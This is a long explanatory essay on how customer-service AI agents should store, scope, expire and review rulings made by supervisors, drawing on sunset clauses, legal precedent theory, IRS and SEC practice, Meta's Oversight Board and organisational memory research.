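The formula doesn't account for whether the rule is right. At 40 uses a week, a wrong refund rule would effectively last forever, and each wrong refund would help keep it in force. Broad rules would also last longer than narrow ones, because they fit more cases. The narrow rule about items up to three days late might apply only once a month and soon expire, while "refund late returns when the customer asks" would stay. A correct rule about Christmas returns would expire every spring, and somebody would have to make it again in December.

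In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem they ran into at IBM. Their software merges similar lessons from an agent's work into guidelines and counts how many lessons support each one. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items a page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had completed without the guideline. The software had no way to recognise that the guideline was harmful, so an engineer had to reword it by hand.

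Jayaram and colleagues conclude that "a popular wrong lesson scores high", and they would not run such a system unattended without some signal of correctness or recency. Their count measures how often agents derived a lesson, and Copilot's timer depends on how recently an agent used an entry, so neither shows whether a ruling is right. The researchers also found that rare lessons mattered. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks with all 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson, but only 2.9 points more with a summary of twelve rules. A timer that keeps only popular entries could discard much of that benefit.

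### Reviewing the rules by hand

CodeRabbit's learnings often record a team's preferences, which the team can't always check against its code. CodeRabbit advises teams to set a quarterly reminder to review their learnings and look for references to old file structures, abandoned patterns and outdated decisions. It suggests starting with the oldest learnings and those from people who are no longer active. When a standard changes, teams should update or delete the old learning, because adding a new one that contradicts it can make reviews inconsistent.

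A review reminder suits rulings better than a timer based on use, because a person can recognise that a popular learning is wrong and keep a rarely used one that is still right. But a reminder doesn't make anyone do the review, and a learning stays in force if nobody does. Many instruction files were never changed after being saved, which suggests that people often neglect voluntary maintenance.

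Reviewing every rule on the same schedule also suits some of them badly. A quarterly review is reasonable for the refund rule in the worked example, far too frequent for the "USD" rule, and far too infrequent for permission to change bank details. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner, a reason, a review trigger and a deletion condition. It also describes one set of notes stored with a hash, a short code computed from a text, of the material they cover. If the material changes, the hash no longer matches and the notes need to be reviewed. The shop could do the same with its supplier agreements, and would then review the refund rule in the week the scheme ended.

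### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

Legislatures have long used sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that these clauses let lawmakers act under uncertainty and decide again once they know more. Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax provisions. She argues that each deadline gives politicians another chance to seek support from the people who benefit.

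The US tax credit for research is an example of routine renewal. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. The expiry dates caused much lobbying and uncertainty, but Congress almost always renewed the credit.

The Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, had a more mixed history. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new dates. In 2010 it extended the remaining temporary powers for a year without changing them. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress banned that practice, and in 2020 it let the remaining powers lapse. The deadlines gave Congress an occasion to reconsider,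 but the information that made the 2015 review serious came from a leak.

Reviews also need staff. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that closed state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its version, in which a commission with its own staff examines each agency, usually every 12 years. The Texas legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977, so these reviews can have consequences. But such histories don't show how many of those agencies would have closed anyway, or how often sunset clauses work.

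An expiry date probably works better for a shop than for a legislature, because a lapse has much smaller consequences there. When a tax credit expires, companies lose money and lobby to get it back, but when the refund rule expires, the agent just asks a supervisor about the next late kettle. The supervisor then has a real case to consider and may have heard that the manufacturer no longer pays. But if the prompt offers a "renew" button and doesn't mention the manufacturer, the supervisor may well choose to renew, as Congress did in 2010.

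## How do courts decide how far a ruling reaches?

An expiry date limits how long the refund rule lasts, but somebody still has to decide which returns it covers until then. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have the same problem, because a decision about one dispute can become law for later ones. Over centuries they have worked out limits. A later judge follows only part of an earlier decision, and only if it came from the right court and the new case doesn't differ in a way that matters. Courts and agencies also give many answers that they refuse to treat as precedent, and a supervisor's hurried approval looks much more like one of those than like a judgment.

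### The part that binds

In law, a precedent is a decided case that later courts must or may follow. Most cases never become precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that the two sides usually agree about the law and dispute only what happened, so the judge has no legal question to settle. When a case does raise a legal question, the judgment sets out the facts, the question, the reasoning, the answer and who won. Later courts must follow the answer, called the *ratio decidendi*. They can use or ignore the judge's other remarks, called *obiter dicta* (things said in passing).

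Chief Justice John Marshall explained this distinction in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). Judges examine the question in front of them carefully, he wrote, but they seldom work out how a general remark would affect every other case. Suppose the supervisor who approved the kettle refund had added, "We look after people whose things break." A judge would treat that as a passing remark. A language model told to write a general rule might well base it on that remark instead of the actual decision, because the remark is already general.

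Even the binding part can be hard to define. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that also contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. That decision could be read as covering ginger beer, drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The supervisor's decision could likewise be read as covering kettles, appliances or faulty goods.

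Judges choose between these levels by reading the whole judgment, since the reasoning usually supports one better than the others. They don't treat the earlier court's own one-sentence summary as binding wording. The shop's agent, by contrast, receives a one-sentence summary, usually without the case, and applies it as worded.

### Who must follow it, and how to avoid it

A court's precedents bind the courts below it. A federal trial judge in New York must follow the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for New York, but not the appeals court for Texas. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case even if later decisions seem to have undermined its reasoning. Only the Supreme Court may overrule its own precedents. A rule store that settles conflicts by counting corrections has no such hierarchy.

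A court overrules a precedent when it decides that the earlier ruling was wrong and should no longer be binding. Courts do this reluctantly and usually require more than disagreement with the earlier decision. From 1898, the House of Lords held that it could not overrule its own decisions. It abandoned that rule in 1966, saying that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development.

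Every court, however junior, can distinguish a precedent. The judge accepts that the earlier decision was right and that its wording covers the new case, then points to a difference in the facts that justifies another result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property held for someone else. A court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case, the recipient has also paid nothing but has already used the property as security for a loan, and a court may let that person keep it.

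This power has two limits. The judge's new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still give the original result in the original case. Under these limits, a support worker could add "unless this is the customer's third refund this year" to "Refund faulty items even after the return window closes", provided the kettle's buyer hadn't already had two refunds that year. The worker could not add "unless the item is more than two days late", because the kettle was returned three days late and would not have qualified for a refund. So a junior person could narrow a senior person's rule but not cancel it, which seems a sensible division of power for a shop too.

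### Horty's reason model

Lawyers learn to distinguish cases fairly easily but have struggled to explain the logic of doing so. If a later judge can always add an exception, it's not obvious that the earlier decision constrains anyone. The philosopher Horty (2011) proposed an answer, the reason model, in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* and later expanded it into a book (Horty, 2025). In this model, a decision establishes a ranking of reasons that later courts must not contradict.

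Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definitions. A factor is a fact that favours one side, and a reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A case has three parts:

- *X* is the set of all the factors present.
- *s* is the side that won.
- *R* is the reason the court gave, which must consist of factors in *X* that favour *s*.

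Write *X*<sup>L</sup> for the factors in *X* that favour the losing side. For any reason *U* on the losing side and any reason *V* on the winning side, the case ranks *U* below *V* under this condition:

*U* < *V* exactly when *U* ⊆ *X*<sup>L</sup> and *R* ⊆ *V*

The court's reason for a decision outranks every reason the losing side had in that case, and so does any reason that includes the court's reason and adds to it. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. A court may decide a new case for either side as long as adding the decision and its stated reason keeps the collection consistent. If no reason available to one side would keep it consistent, the court must decide for the other side.

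The kettle case has one factor for the customer, that the item was faulty, and one against, that it was late. The supervisor gave the refund because the kettle was faulty. The ranking is therefore:

{late} < {faulty}

Now suppose a toaster comes back late and faulty, and the customer had reported the fault on day 25, before the window closed. The early report is an added factor in the customer's favour. The only available reason for refusing is that the toaster is late, and a refusal on that ground would mean:

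{faulty} < {late}

A ruling for the shop would contradict the kettle decision, so the shop must pay. It doesn't matter that the kettle case had no early report, because the report only strengthens the customer's position.

Next, a blender comes back late and faulty from a customer who has already had two refunds this year. The shop still can't refuse because the blender is late. But it can refuse because this would be the third refund, which gives:

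{late} < {faulty} < {third refund}

The shop can pay for the blender or treat it differently from the kettle and refuse. Either decision is consistent with the kettle ruling, because the supervisor never compared a fault with a run of refunds. If the shop pays because the blender is faulty, it extends the precedent, and a fault now outweighs lateness and a third refund together. If it refuses, it must also refuse the next late, faulty item from someone on their third refund, unless that customer has something new in their favour.

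| Return | For the customer | Against | What the kettle decision requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Faulty; reported on day 25 | Late | Refund |
| Blender | Faulty | Late; third refund this year | Nothing; the shop may refund or refuse |
| Lamp | None | Late | Nothing; the supervisor's reason is absent |

### What the model leaves open

The model takes the factors as given, and its results depend heavily on them. If "late" is a single factor, the model treats day 33 and day 60 the same, so the shop would have to refund a faulty toaster returned on day 60. The shop could avoid this by treating "a month late" as a separate factor against the customer. Mullins leaves out extensions of the model that handle facts that vary by degree, such as the number of days, but even with those, somebody must still decide that the number of days matters.

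Missing information is also a problem. Mullins asks whether a court that doesn't know if a dog was on a leash should conclude that it wasn't, and argues that the answer depends on the factor. Agents constantly face the same question. A customer's email that doesn't mention earlier refunds is no evidence that there weren't any, so the agent has to check the account.

The reason the court gave also matters in the reason model, but not in its rival, the result model. Under the result model, an earlier decision binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winner, which means that it has every factor that favoured the winner before and no new factor for the loser. Suppose the kettle's buyer had been a customer for ten years, which the supervisor knew but didn't mention, and a first-time customer now returns a faulty iron late. The shop must refund the iron under the reason model, because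 the supervisor relied only on the fault, but may refuse under the result model, because the new buyer isn't a long-standing customer.

That gives a shop a cautious way to use rulings that came without reasons. If the software has kept the facts of the case, the agent can apply the ruling only to cases at least as strong and ask about the rest, though it would then ask more often.

Judges don't always respect the stated reason either. Mullins describes courts reading an old decision as if it had rested on more facts than the original court relied on. In his example, a court holds that an airline discriminated by refusing a passenger's dog, and gives as its reason that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash or in a cage. A later court that doesn't want to allow loose dogs on planes says the earlier decision depended on the dog being restrained as well as being an assistance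 animal. Mullins proves that if courts can do this without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and the reasons in a judgment constrain nobody. He thinks courts that do this are partly overruling the old decision and should have to justify it as such.

Some of this rereading would probably be good for saved rulings too. "It's faulty" was a hurried remark, and it would be odd to hold the shop to it more strictly than judges hold each other to published opinions.

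### Similar wording and the same case

Most rule stores choose entries by similarity of meaning, which doesn't show whether a difference between two cases helps or hurts the customer. Suppose the email about the kettle had one more sentence, either "I told you about the fault on day 25" or "This is my third refund this year". Both versions would still be very close to the original, but in the reason model the shop must pay the first customer and can refuse the second. An email about a sofa with a broken spring may look quite different from the kettle email, although its factors could be exactly the same.

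What counts as similar also depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. An embedding computed before anyone asks the question can't reflect it.

Legal search tools use similarity as well, but lawyers need more from them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *LLM Agents in Law*, that results must also come from the right jurisdiction, be valid at the right date, and allow a reader to trace the evidence. A trade-secrets example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows why. The plaintiff wins one case and loses another in which the plaintiff's position was stronger. Under the result model, a third case must then go to the plaintiff because of the first and to the defendant because of the second. A judge whose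 search found both decisions could not tell which to follow without knowing which court made each one and whether a court had since overruled either.

A shop's software could still use similarity search to find candidate rulings, then have a model list the factors in each, so that the agent compares factors before it follows a ruling. The model will sometimes misread an email, but a person can check its list of factors.

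### Answers that officials refuse to treat as precedent

A taxpayer who plans an unusual transaction can ask the US Internal Revenue Service how the tax rules apply to it. That taxpayer can rely on the reply, called a private letter ruling, if the facts were as stated. The service publishes these letters with identifying details removed, but Congress provided in section 6110(k)(3) of the tax code that they "may not be used or cited as precedent" unless regulations allow it. These rulings are about the closest legal parallel to the kettle refund, because one person asked about one set of facts and an official answered without anyone arguing the other side.

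US federal appeals courts mark more than 80% of their opinions as "unpublished". The courts post these opinions online but generally don't regard them as binding. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), Judge Alex Kozinski compared such an opinion to "a letter from the court to parties familiar with the facts". Because the readers know the facts, the judges can leave them out. An opinion meant to bind others must state the facts fully and use wording that will work in cases the judges haven't seen, and Kozinski argued that judges couldn't put that much effort into every appeal.

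Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1, courts must let lawyers cite federal unpublished opinions issued since the start of 2007. Each court still decides how much weight to give those opinions, and the rule doesn't cover older ones. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a panel of judges held that the Constitution requires courts to treat all their decisions as precedent, but the full court withdrew that opinion within months because the dispute had ended.

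Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, use no-action letters to tell a company that they won't recommend enforcement if it goes ahead with a plan it has described. The letters don't bind the commissioners or the courts.

People rely on all three anyway. The committee that drafted Rule 32.1 noted that lawyers were citing unpublished opinions even in courts that prohibited it. Donna Nagy's *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998) examines court decisions that relied on staff letters. In 1992, SEC staff told the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that it could leave a shareholder proposal about discrimination against gay employees off its ballot, and that they would treat other proposals about employment policy the same way. Shareholders sued, arguing that the SEC had made a rule without the public consultation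 that the law requires. They lost on appeal in 1995, largely because such letters are not binding. The policy kept such proposals off company ballots for about six years, until the commissioners dropped it in 1998.

This reliance is reasonable up to a point. A past answer is good evidence of what an office will do next, whatever its official status. The Treasury's rules on tax penalties reflect this by letting taxpayers cite other people's private letter rulings in support of a position. But the same rules give a ruling less weight if the details deleted from it may have affected the result, and very little weight to most rulings more than ten years old. A careful tax lawyer therefore discounts an old letter for missing context and age, while the shop's agent receives a sentence that begins with RULE and has no reason to do the same.

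### Making policy one case at a time

The US Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that government agencies may make policy through single cases. The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while the SEC was considering how to reorganise the company. No rule prohibited this and the SEC didn't find that they had committed fraud, but it refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders.

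The Court had sent the case back in 1943 because the SEC had relied on old court decisions that didn't support its conclusion, and judges may uphold an agency only on the grounds it gave. The SEC then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and this time the Court agreed. The majority held that agencies should make general rules where they can, but may choose to proceed case by case. They may face a problem that they could not have foreseen, that is too varied for a general rule, or that is so new that their judgement about it is still tentative. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that the managers had lost their rights under a law that didn't exist when they bought the stock.

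*Chenery* gives the shop some support for letting refund policy grow out of individual returns, but much less for a rule store. The majority valued case-by-case decisions partly because they let an agency avoid committing itself to a rule too early, whereas software that turns the first kettle return into a rule commits the shop immediately. The SEC also had to explain its decision in writing, twice, to judges who could reject it.

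### Identical content in a parallel context

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to decide how far a single ruling should reach across billions of posts. Its Oversight Board, an independent panel funded through a trust, reviews decisions to remove or keep particular posts. The Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) makes each decision binding on Meta for the post in question. If Meta finds "identical content with parallel context", it must also consider whether applying the decision there is technically and operationally feasible. The Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) still include procedures for carrying out decisions.

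Bickert (2021), in *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, explained how Facebook (now Meta) would apply the test. Policy staff read the decision to work out what counts as identical and which contexts are parallel. If the Board orders the removal of an image, staff may remove other posts that share it with the same sentiment, but they leave up posts that share it to condemn it. They don't automatically apply the decision to content that is merely similar. If the Board has made a recommendation about such content, the company's policy writers consider the question. Meta describes much the same test today and acknowledges that its systems can't identify some posts that look nearly identical.

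Under such a test, the approval for the kettle would cover the same fault in the same sort of kettle, returned about three days late. The decision about the toaster on day 60 would go to whoever sets the returns policy. The shop would save far less labour, but whoever made policy would know they were doing so.

The Board applies its own past decisions more loosely, treating them as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. It also picks cases for their potential to guide later ones, invites a statement from the person who posted the content, and publishes its reasons. Under each case summary, the Board notes that summaries have no precedential value, so anyone who wants to rely on a decision has to read it in full.

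Meta also has a much blunter tool, its Media Matching Service banks, which store images that reviewers have judged to break the rules so that software can remove every matching post. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon of Colombian police beating someone, even though Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters that kind of bank. The software then removed identical posts, and 210 of the 215 people who appealed won.

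Those 210 successful appeals, in which reviewers decided that the cartoon was allowed, should have been more than enough to correct the mistake. Meta's monitoring software even alerted engineers to them, but about a month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank. Each appeal was about a single post, and apparently none of the reviewers who decided them was responsible for the bank.

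The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals should trigger a review of the stored image, and that Meta should publish error rates for its banks. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to carry out the first recommendation in part. This suggests that the shop's rule may stay in place even after a long run of successful complaints.

### Does a supervisor's yes deserve the same force?

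Comparing the supervisor's answer to a court ruling makes it seem more carefully considered than it was. In court, the losing side has good reason to point out how a broad ruling would affect the next case. The judge writes down reasons, the loser can often appeal, and everyone knows the decision may bind people outside the case. Almost none of this was true when the supervisor said yes. Many trial judges also decide quickly and explain little, but their decisions generally don't bind other judges.

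The reasons for following precedent are also weaker in a shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers why courts should follow even decisions they think are wrong. Equal treatment can't justify it, because one person's undeserved luck doesn't entitle the next person to the same. Expectations alone can't justify it either, because people are entitled to expect consistency only from an institution that already practises it or has some other good reason to. Predictability is a better reason, because people who can foresee courts' decisions can plan around them. But customers can't read the shop's rule store, so a wrong rule gives them very little to plan with.

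Equal treatment does matter where several answers are equally good. If the shop could reasonably count its 30 days from purchase or from delivery, it should pick one and stick to it. For everything else, the encyclopedia's distinction between theoretical and practical authority is useful. A decision has theoretical authority if the process behind it gives good reason to think it is correct, and practical authority if others must follow it whether or not it is correct. The supervisor's yes has a little theoretical authority, but most rule stores give it practical authority.

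Defenders of saved rulings can fairly reply that software can re-examine old decisions far more cheaply than courts can. A judge has to wait for somebody to bring the right case. The shop could run last year's 2,080 late returns through a proposed rule and list the ones that would come out differently, for about $21 at one cent each. The supervisor would see the lamp and the toaster within minutes of approving the kettle, whereas a court might wait years for equivalent cases. Overruling a decision also disrupts less, because few customers will have made plans based on a rule they never saw.

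This is a real advantage over courts, and it could justify applying rulings more widely than the way they were made would otherwise warrant. But the list only shows which refunds would change, and somebody with authority still has to decide which changes are right. Meta's cartoon also shows that making rulings easy to re-examine does nothing if nobody has the job of acting on the results. If a shop never looks at the list, its rulings bind like a supreme court's even though they were made with as little procedure as a private letter ruling.

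### Guiding AI with stored cases

Researchers have tried to make software reason from precedents since the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that compared trade-secret disputes with earlier cases and produced arguments for both sides. Recent proposals use cases to guide language models. In 2023, a team at the University of Washington with funding from OpenAI suggested building a public repository of such cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how the team starts with a few seed cases, asks experts which dimensions matter, and has a language model vary the cases along those dimensions to produce many more. AI models would then extrapolate from this collection in new situations.

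Decided cases are expected to define limits more precisely than a principle such as "be fair to customers", which leaves open what fairness means for a toaster. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* presents this mostly as a theoretical advantage, and its author has since begun working with the team. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, offers some evidence from a related method. It compared decisions based on a group's past cases with decisions based on its written rules. For four of the five groups studied, the case-based decisions matched the group's own judgements significantly more often.

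Cases may work best together with rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares models that consult detailed safety rules with models trained on worked examples of right and wrong behaviour. It then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train models to reason with cases as well as rules. The trained models were less likely to produce harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. One would expect a model with a broad prohibition and no examples of its limits to refuse too much. However, the result concerns training, and an agent might not do as well with cases it retrieves from a store.

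The Washington method would suit the shop's problem well. Before saving anything, a model could vary the details of the kettle case that matter, such as the fault, the delay, the price and the customer's earlier refunds, and ask the supervisor about a handful of the resulting cases. These would probably include the faulty toaster on day 60 and the working lamp on day 33. Answering would take the supervisor a few minutes instead of a few seconds, but after two or three cases they would probably notice that they were being asked about more than one kettle.

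## What has research on organisations found about stored answers and rules?

Companies stored their experts' answers for reuse decades before language models, and researchers observed some of them doing it. Storing an answer proved easier than judging later whether it fits a new case. Experienced staff make that judgement so quickly that designers tend to overlook it. Other researchers have measured how organisations accumulate rules and how fast they lose knowledge, and have traced how repeated exceptions become normal.

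### Answer Garden

The closest ancestor of today's rule stores is Answer Garden, which Mark Ackerman and Thomas Malone described in 1990. A user looked for an answer by clicking through branching questions about the problem. If the answer wasn't there, the user typed a question, and the software sent it anonymously to an expert. The expert replied by email and, if the question was common, added the question and answer to the database.

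Ackerman (1994), in *Augmenting the Organizational Memory*, tested Answer Garden, a database of questions and answers, on a research group at MIT and a Harvard evening class. It covered the X Window System, software for building graphical interfaces. Of 59 potential users, 35 tried it, in 194 sessions. Six users accounted for 61% of the sessions, and 17 gave up after a short time. The database started with about 225 questions and answers on a subject with thousands of possible questions, so users wrote to an expert in about half of the sessions.

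Users were happy if they got a correct answer quickly, and they didn't mind whether it came from the database or a person. But about a third had problems with answers that were too general or too specific, or that explained too much or too little. Ackerman suggested that this was because people normally avoid taking questions to the top expert, since they don't want to look ignorant. They ask a colleague nearer their own level, who gives an answer they can use. Peter Blau described something similar at a US federal agency in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Under the agency's rules, staff were supposed to take difficult cases to their supervisor, but they consulted each other.

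Answer Garden removed the embarrassment of asking a question, but that embarrassment had also helped match questions to people. An AI agent has no reputation to protect either, so it asks whomever its builders tell it to ask. The shop's agent asked a supervisor about the late kettle return, though a clerk who handles returns all day might have known more about late ones.

Four of the seven outside experts wrote long, formal answers. They knew strangers would read them, so they generalised from the question immediately and tried to cover special cases. Several also saw each answer as a public "badge" of their competence. The supervisor who approved the kettle refund did none of this, thinking only one customer was involved. So people seem to answer differently when they know others will reuse the answer, and they do some of the generalising themselves instead of leaving it to a language model.

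This extra care takes time, and users actually wanted short answers. Five of the experts feared that questions would overwhelm them and demanded the right to refuse them. Some used that right for almost half of the study, although nobody outside the core team got more than two questions a week.

### An expiry date in 1991

Ackerman (1993), in *Definitional and Contextual Issues in Organizational and Group Memories*, followed six organisations that used or tried to use Answer Garden. Only one used it extensively. Most started with old emails, which they had to rewrite because the people asking had included irrelevant details and the people answering had relied on shared knowledge, such as which computer the asker had. Staff worded answers especially carefully when readers might take them for official policy.

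Every Answer Garden entry had an expiry date, on which the software reminded the entry's owner to check it. One surviving entry, which contains part of Ackerman's *Answer Garden and the Organization of Expertise* (1991), has a header listing the author, an expert's address, the date of the last change and an expiry date two years after that change. A setting hides the author's name from readers, but the name stays in the record.

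Of the seven current products in the earlier comparison, only CodeRabbit's has a similar record of who made an entry and when, and no maker describes reminding an entry's owner on a set date. The reminder in the system Ackerman studied didn't ensure that anyone checked the answer, and his field study was too short to show whether it worked. Still, the system's designers evidently thought that each of its few hundred answers should have an owner.

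### The expert no longer decides what to save

In Answer Garden, the expert judged whether an answer was worth keeping. *Agent Assist* (Mani, Gantayat and colleagues, 2018) describes a help-desk system at IBM that makes this judgement automatically. When a user is dissatisfied with its answers, the system transfers the conversation to a member of the support staff. A component called Learning on the Job then extracts possible question-and-answer pairs from their exchange and gives each pair a weight. Once the weight passes a threshold, the software adds the pair to its knowledge. Support staff can also review and edit the candidate pairs, and approve or reject them straight away.

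More than 650 projects inside IBM used Agent Assist, which had taken in over 300,000 pairs, many from manuals and old tickets. The threshold should give some protection against one odd answer, if a pair gains weight only when it comes up repeatedly. But Mani and colleagues don't explain how the software calculates the weight or report how many of the pairs were right. Their system also learns from positive feedback, which a customer may give to a wrong answer that suits them.

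Tiledesk's current product stores an answer after just one closed request. Over about three decades, the decision to save an answer has moved from the expert who gave it to software the expert may not know about.

### Putting the context back

*Considering an Organization's Memory* (Ackerman and Halverson, 1998) is a study of a telephone hotline at a Silicon Valley company, where staff answered employees' questions about benefits. In one call, an employee, called Michelle in the paper, said the company's eye-care provider had no record of her coverage. Joan, who took the call, checked a database built from payroll records and found Michelle was covered. Joan then asked a senior colleague, Nichole, what to do. Nichole told her to call the provider, find out what it wanted, and pass the problem to the benefits department.

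Nichole's answer was a ruling, and a language model could easily turn it into "RULE: If a provider shows no coverage for a covered employee, escalate to Benefits." But Joan didn't follow it. While still talking to Michelle, she vaguely remembered a similar call in which the provider had accepted her word. So she phoned the provider and confirmed that Michelle was covered, and the provider agreed to send the form Michelle needed, without the benefits department having to get involved.

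Ackerman and Halverson use the call to explain why stored answers are hard to reuse. When people store information, they have to remove most of its context, because the full detail would overwhelm later readers. Whoever uses the information must then give it a new context by judging whether the source is reliable, what has changed, and what the information means for the case at hand. Joan knew that the payroll data was more reliable on benefits than the other employee database, and that she could treat Nichole's instruction as advice. She presumably also knew that the benefits department looked down on the hotline, and that a needless escalation would make this worse. Someone writing a knowledge base would probably leave that out.

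An agent in Joan's place could supply some of this context. Joan had to start answering within 45 to 60 seconds, which left her no time to search documents, but an agent can read a great deal in a minute. It could also have found the earlier call that Joan barely remembered, if somebody had recorded how that call ended.

But staff write records for the readers they expect. In *Reexamining Organizational Memory*, a shorter article based on at least 300 calls to the same hotline, Joan leaves most details of a routine call out of the record because she expects nobody to look at it again. *Organizational Memory as Objects, Processes, and Trajectories* (Ackerman and Halverson, 2004) develops the point that expected future use affects what people store. An agent that learns from such records is reading notes by people who assumed any reader would already know how the office worked.

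The agent also has to know what information it lacks. For the toaster returned on day 60, the shop's agent can look up the price, the purchase date and the customer's earlier refunds, but not whether the supervisor meant the kettle refund as policy or as a quick way to end a conversation. A colleague who had worked with the supervisor might guess, and would often be right.

Ackerman and Halverson expect small, simple memories to be the easiest to reuse, and that seems true of agents too. An agent needs almost no context to reuse "The shop counts the 30 days from delivery", but it needs a lot to reuse "Refund faulty items after the window closes". Their evidence is a close reading of a few calls at one company, so it shows how people restore context but not how often they get it wrong.

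### Lessons without their history

Organisations also keep what they have learned in routines, a term that covers rules, procedures, conventions and habits. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviews the research on how this works. A routine lets new staff benefit from experience they never had, though it preserves "the lessons, but not the history". The shop's staff can therefore keep refunding faulty goods long after everyone who remembers the kettle has left.

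Levitt and March warn about superstitious learning, in which people are confident they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. It is most likely when results hardly depend on what anyone does. Suppose the shop saves the broad refund rule in January, just as its courier stops losing parcels. Customer ratings rise, and the shop credits the rule. An organisation that succeeds whatever it does becomes committed to the routines it happened to try first, while one that fails whatever it does keeps changing its routines.

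Software that counts a rule's successes can make the same mistake. If 95% of customers would have been satisfied anyway, a useless rule will have about 95 successes after 100 uses. Some of the agents Nakayashiki tested made the opposite error and abandoned the more reliable tool after one unlucky failure.

In a competency trap, the organisation is right about what works best today. Practice makes a familiar procedure cheaper, so a better procedure looks worse when somebody first tries it. Levitt and March give the standard formula for this effect, which researchers first found in aircraft factories. If the first unit costs *C*<sub>1</sub> and *a* measures how fast people learn, the cost of unit *n* is:

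*C*<sub>*n*</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>

Suppose the shop's staff took ten minutes over their first refund, and each doubling of experience cuts the time by 20%, so *a* is about 0.32. The hundredth refund takes them 2.3 minutes. Arranging a repair takes eight minutes the first time and improves at the same rate. With equal practice, repairs would always be 20% quicker than refunds. But each of the first 49 repairs would take longer than a refund does now, so a shop that tried five would probably go back to refunds.

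An agent's rule store improves with practice, even though its weights don't. If the store has forty notes about refunds and none about repairs, the agent will handle refunds better, and its success rates will seem to justify continuing to choose refunds.

### Learning from a single case

A shop that bases a rule on the kettle case is learning from a sample of one. Organisations often have to do this because some events are too rare to wait for a second example. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they do it. An organisation can study the event in more detail, interpret it in several ways and ask what different people think of the result. It can also consider events that nearly happened. Airlines, for example, can learn from near-collisions, which are much more common than collisions.

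These methods have limits. A near-collision suggests both that flying is dangerous, because two planes almost hit each other, and that the precautions work, because they didn't. Levitt and March add that imagined histories introduce their own errors.

March and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on what an event means and being right about it. An organisation needs some agreement to act, but its members may all agree on a mistake. A rule store gives every copy of the agent the same sentence about the kettle, so they all agree at once, but without the close study that might have made the sentence more accurate.

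The choice of event differs too. According to *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer, March, Sproull & Tamuz (1991)* (2007), a set of notes on the paper, an event becomes critical through its place in history, its effect on what people believe, or its power as a metaphor. The kettle case had none of these qualities, and became the shop's leading case because the kettle's owner wrote in before the agent had a rule.

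### A university's rules

March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, coded a large archive of rules at Stanford University to find out what leads an organisation to create, change and suspend its rules. The archive covered matters such as student conduct, faculty appointments, accounting and purchasing. Zhou's earlier study of Stanford's academic rules from 1891 to 1987 had found that new rules tended to follow crises and external shocks, while changes to existing rules depended more on the university's own experience and on what was already on its agenda.

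Schulz (1998) studied a large US research university and found that the more rules it had, the more slowly it added new ones. One might expect the opposite, since rules create exceptions and disputes that need further rules. Schulz's explanation is that an organisation with many rules handles more of its problems by routine, so it has less experience of new situations and learns less from them.

For an agent, this would mean that each standing rule leads to fewer escalations, and so to fewer rulings and fewer new rules. If a shop's agent made fifty rules in its first year and five in its third, the rules may now cover nearly everything, or the agent may be forcing new kinds of case into old rules. Schulz's result doesn't show which is happening in a given shop, but it suggests that a slowdown is weak evidence of success.

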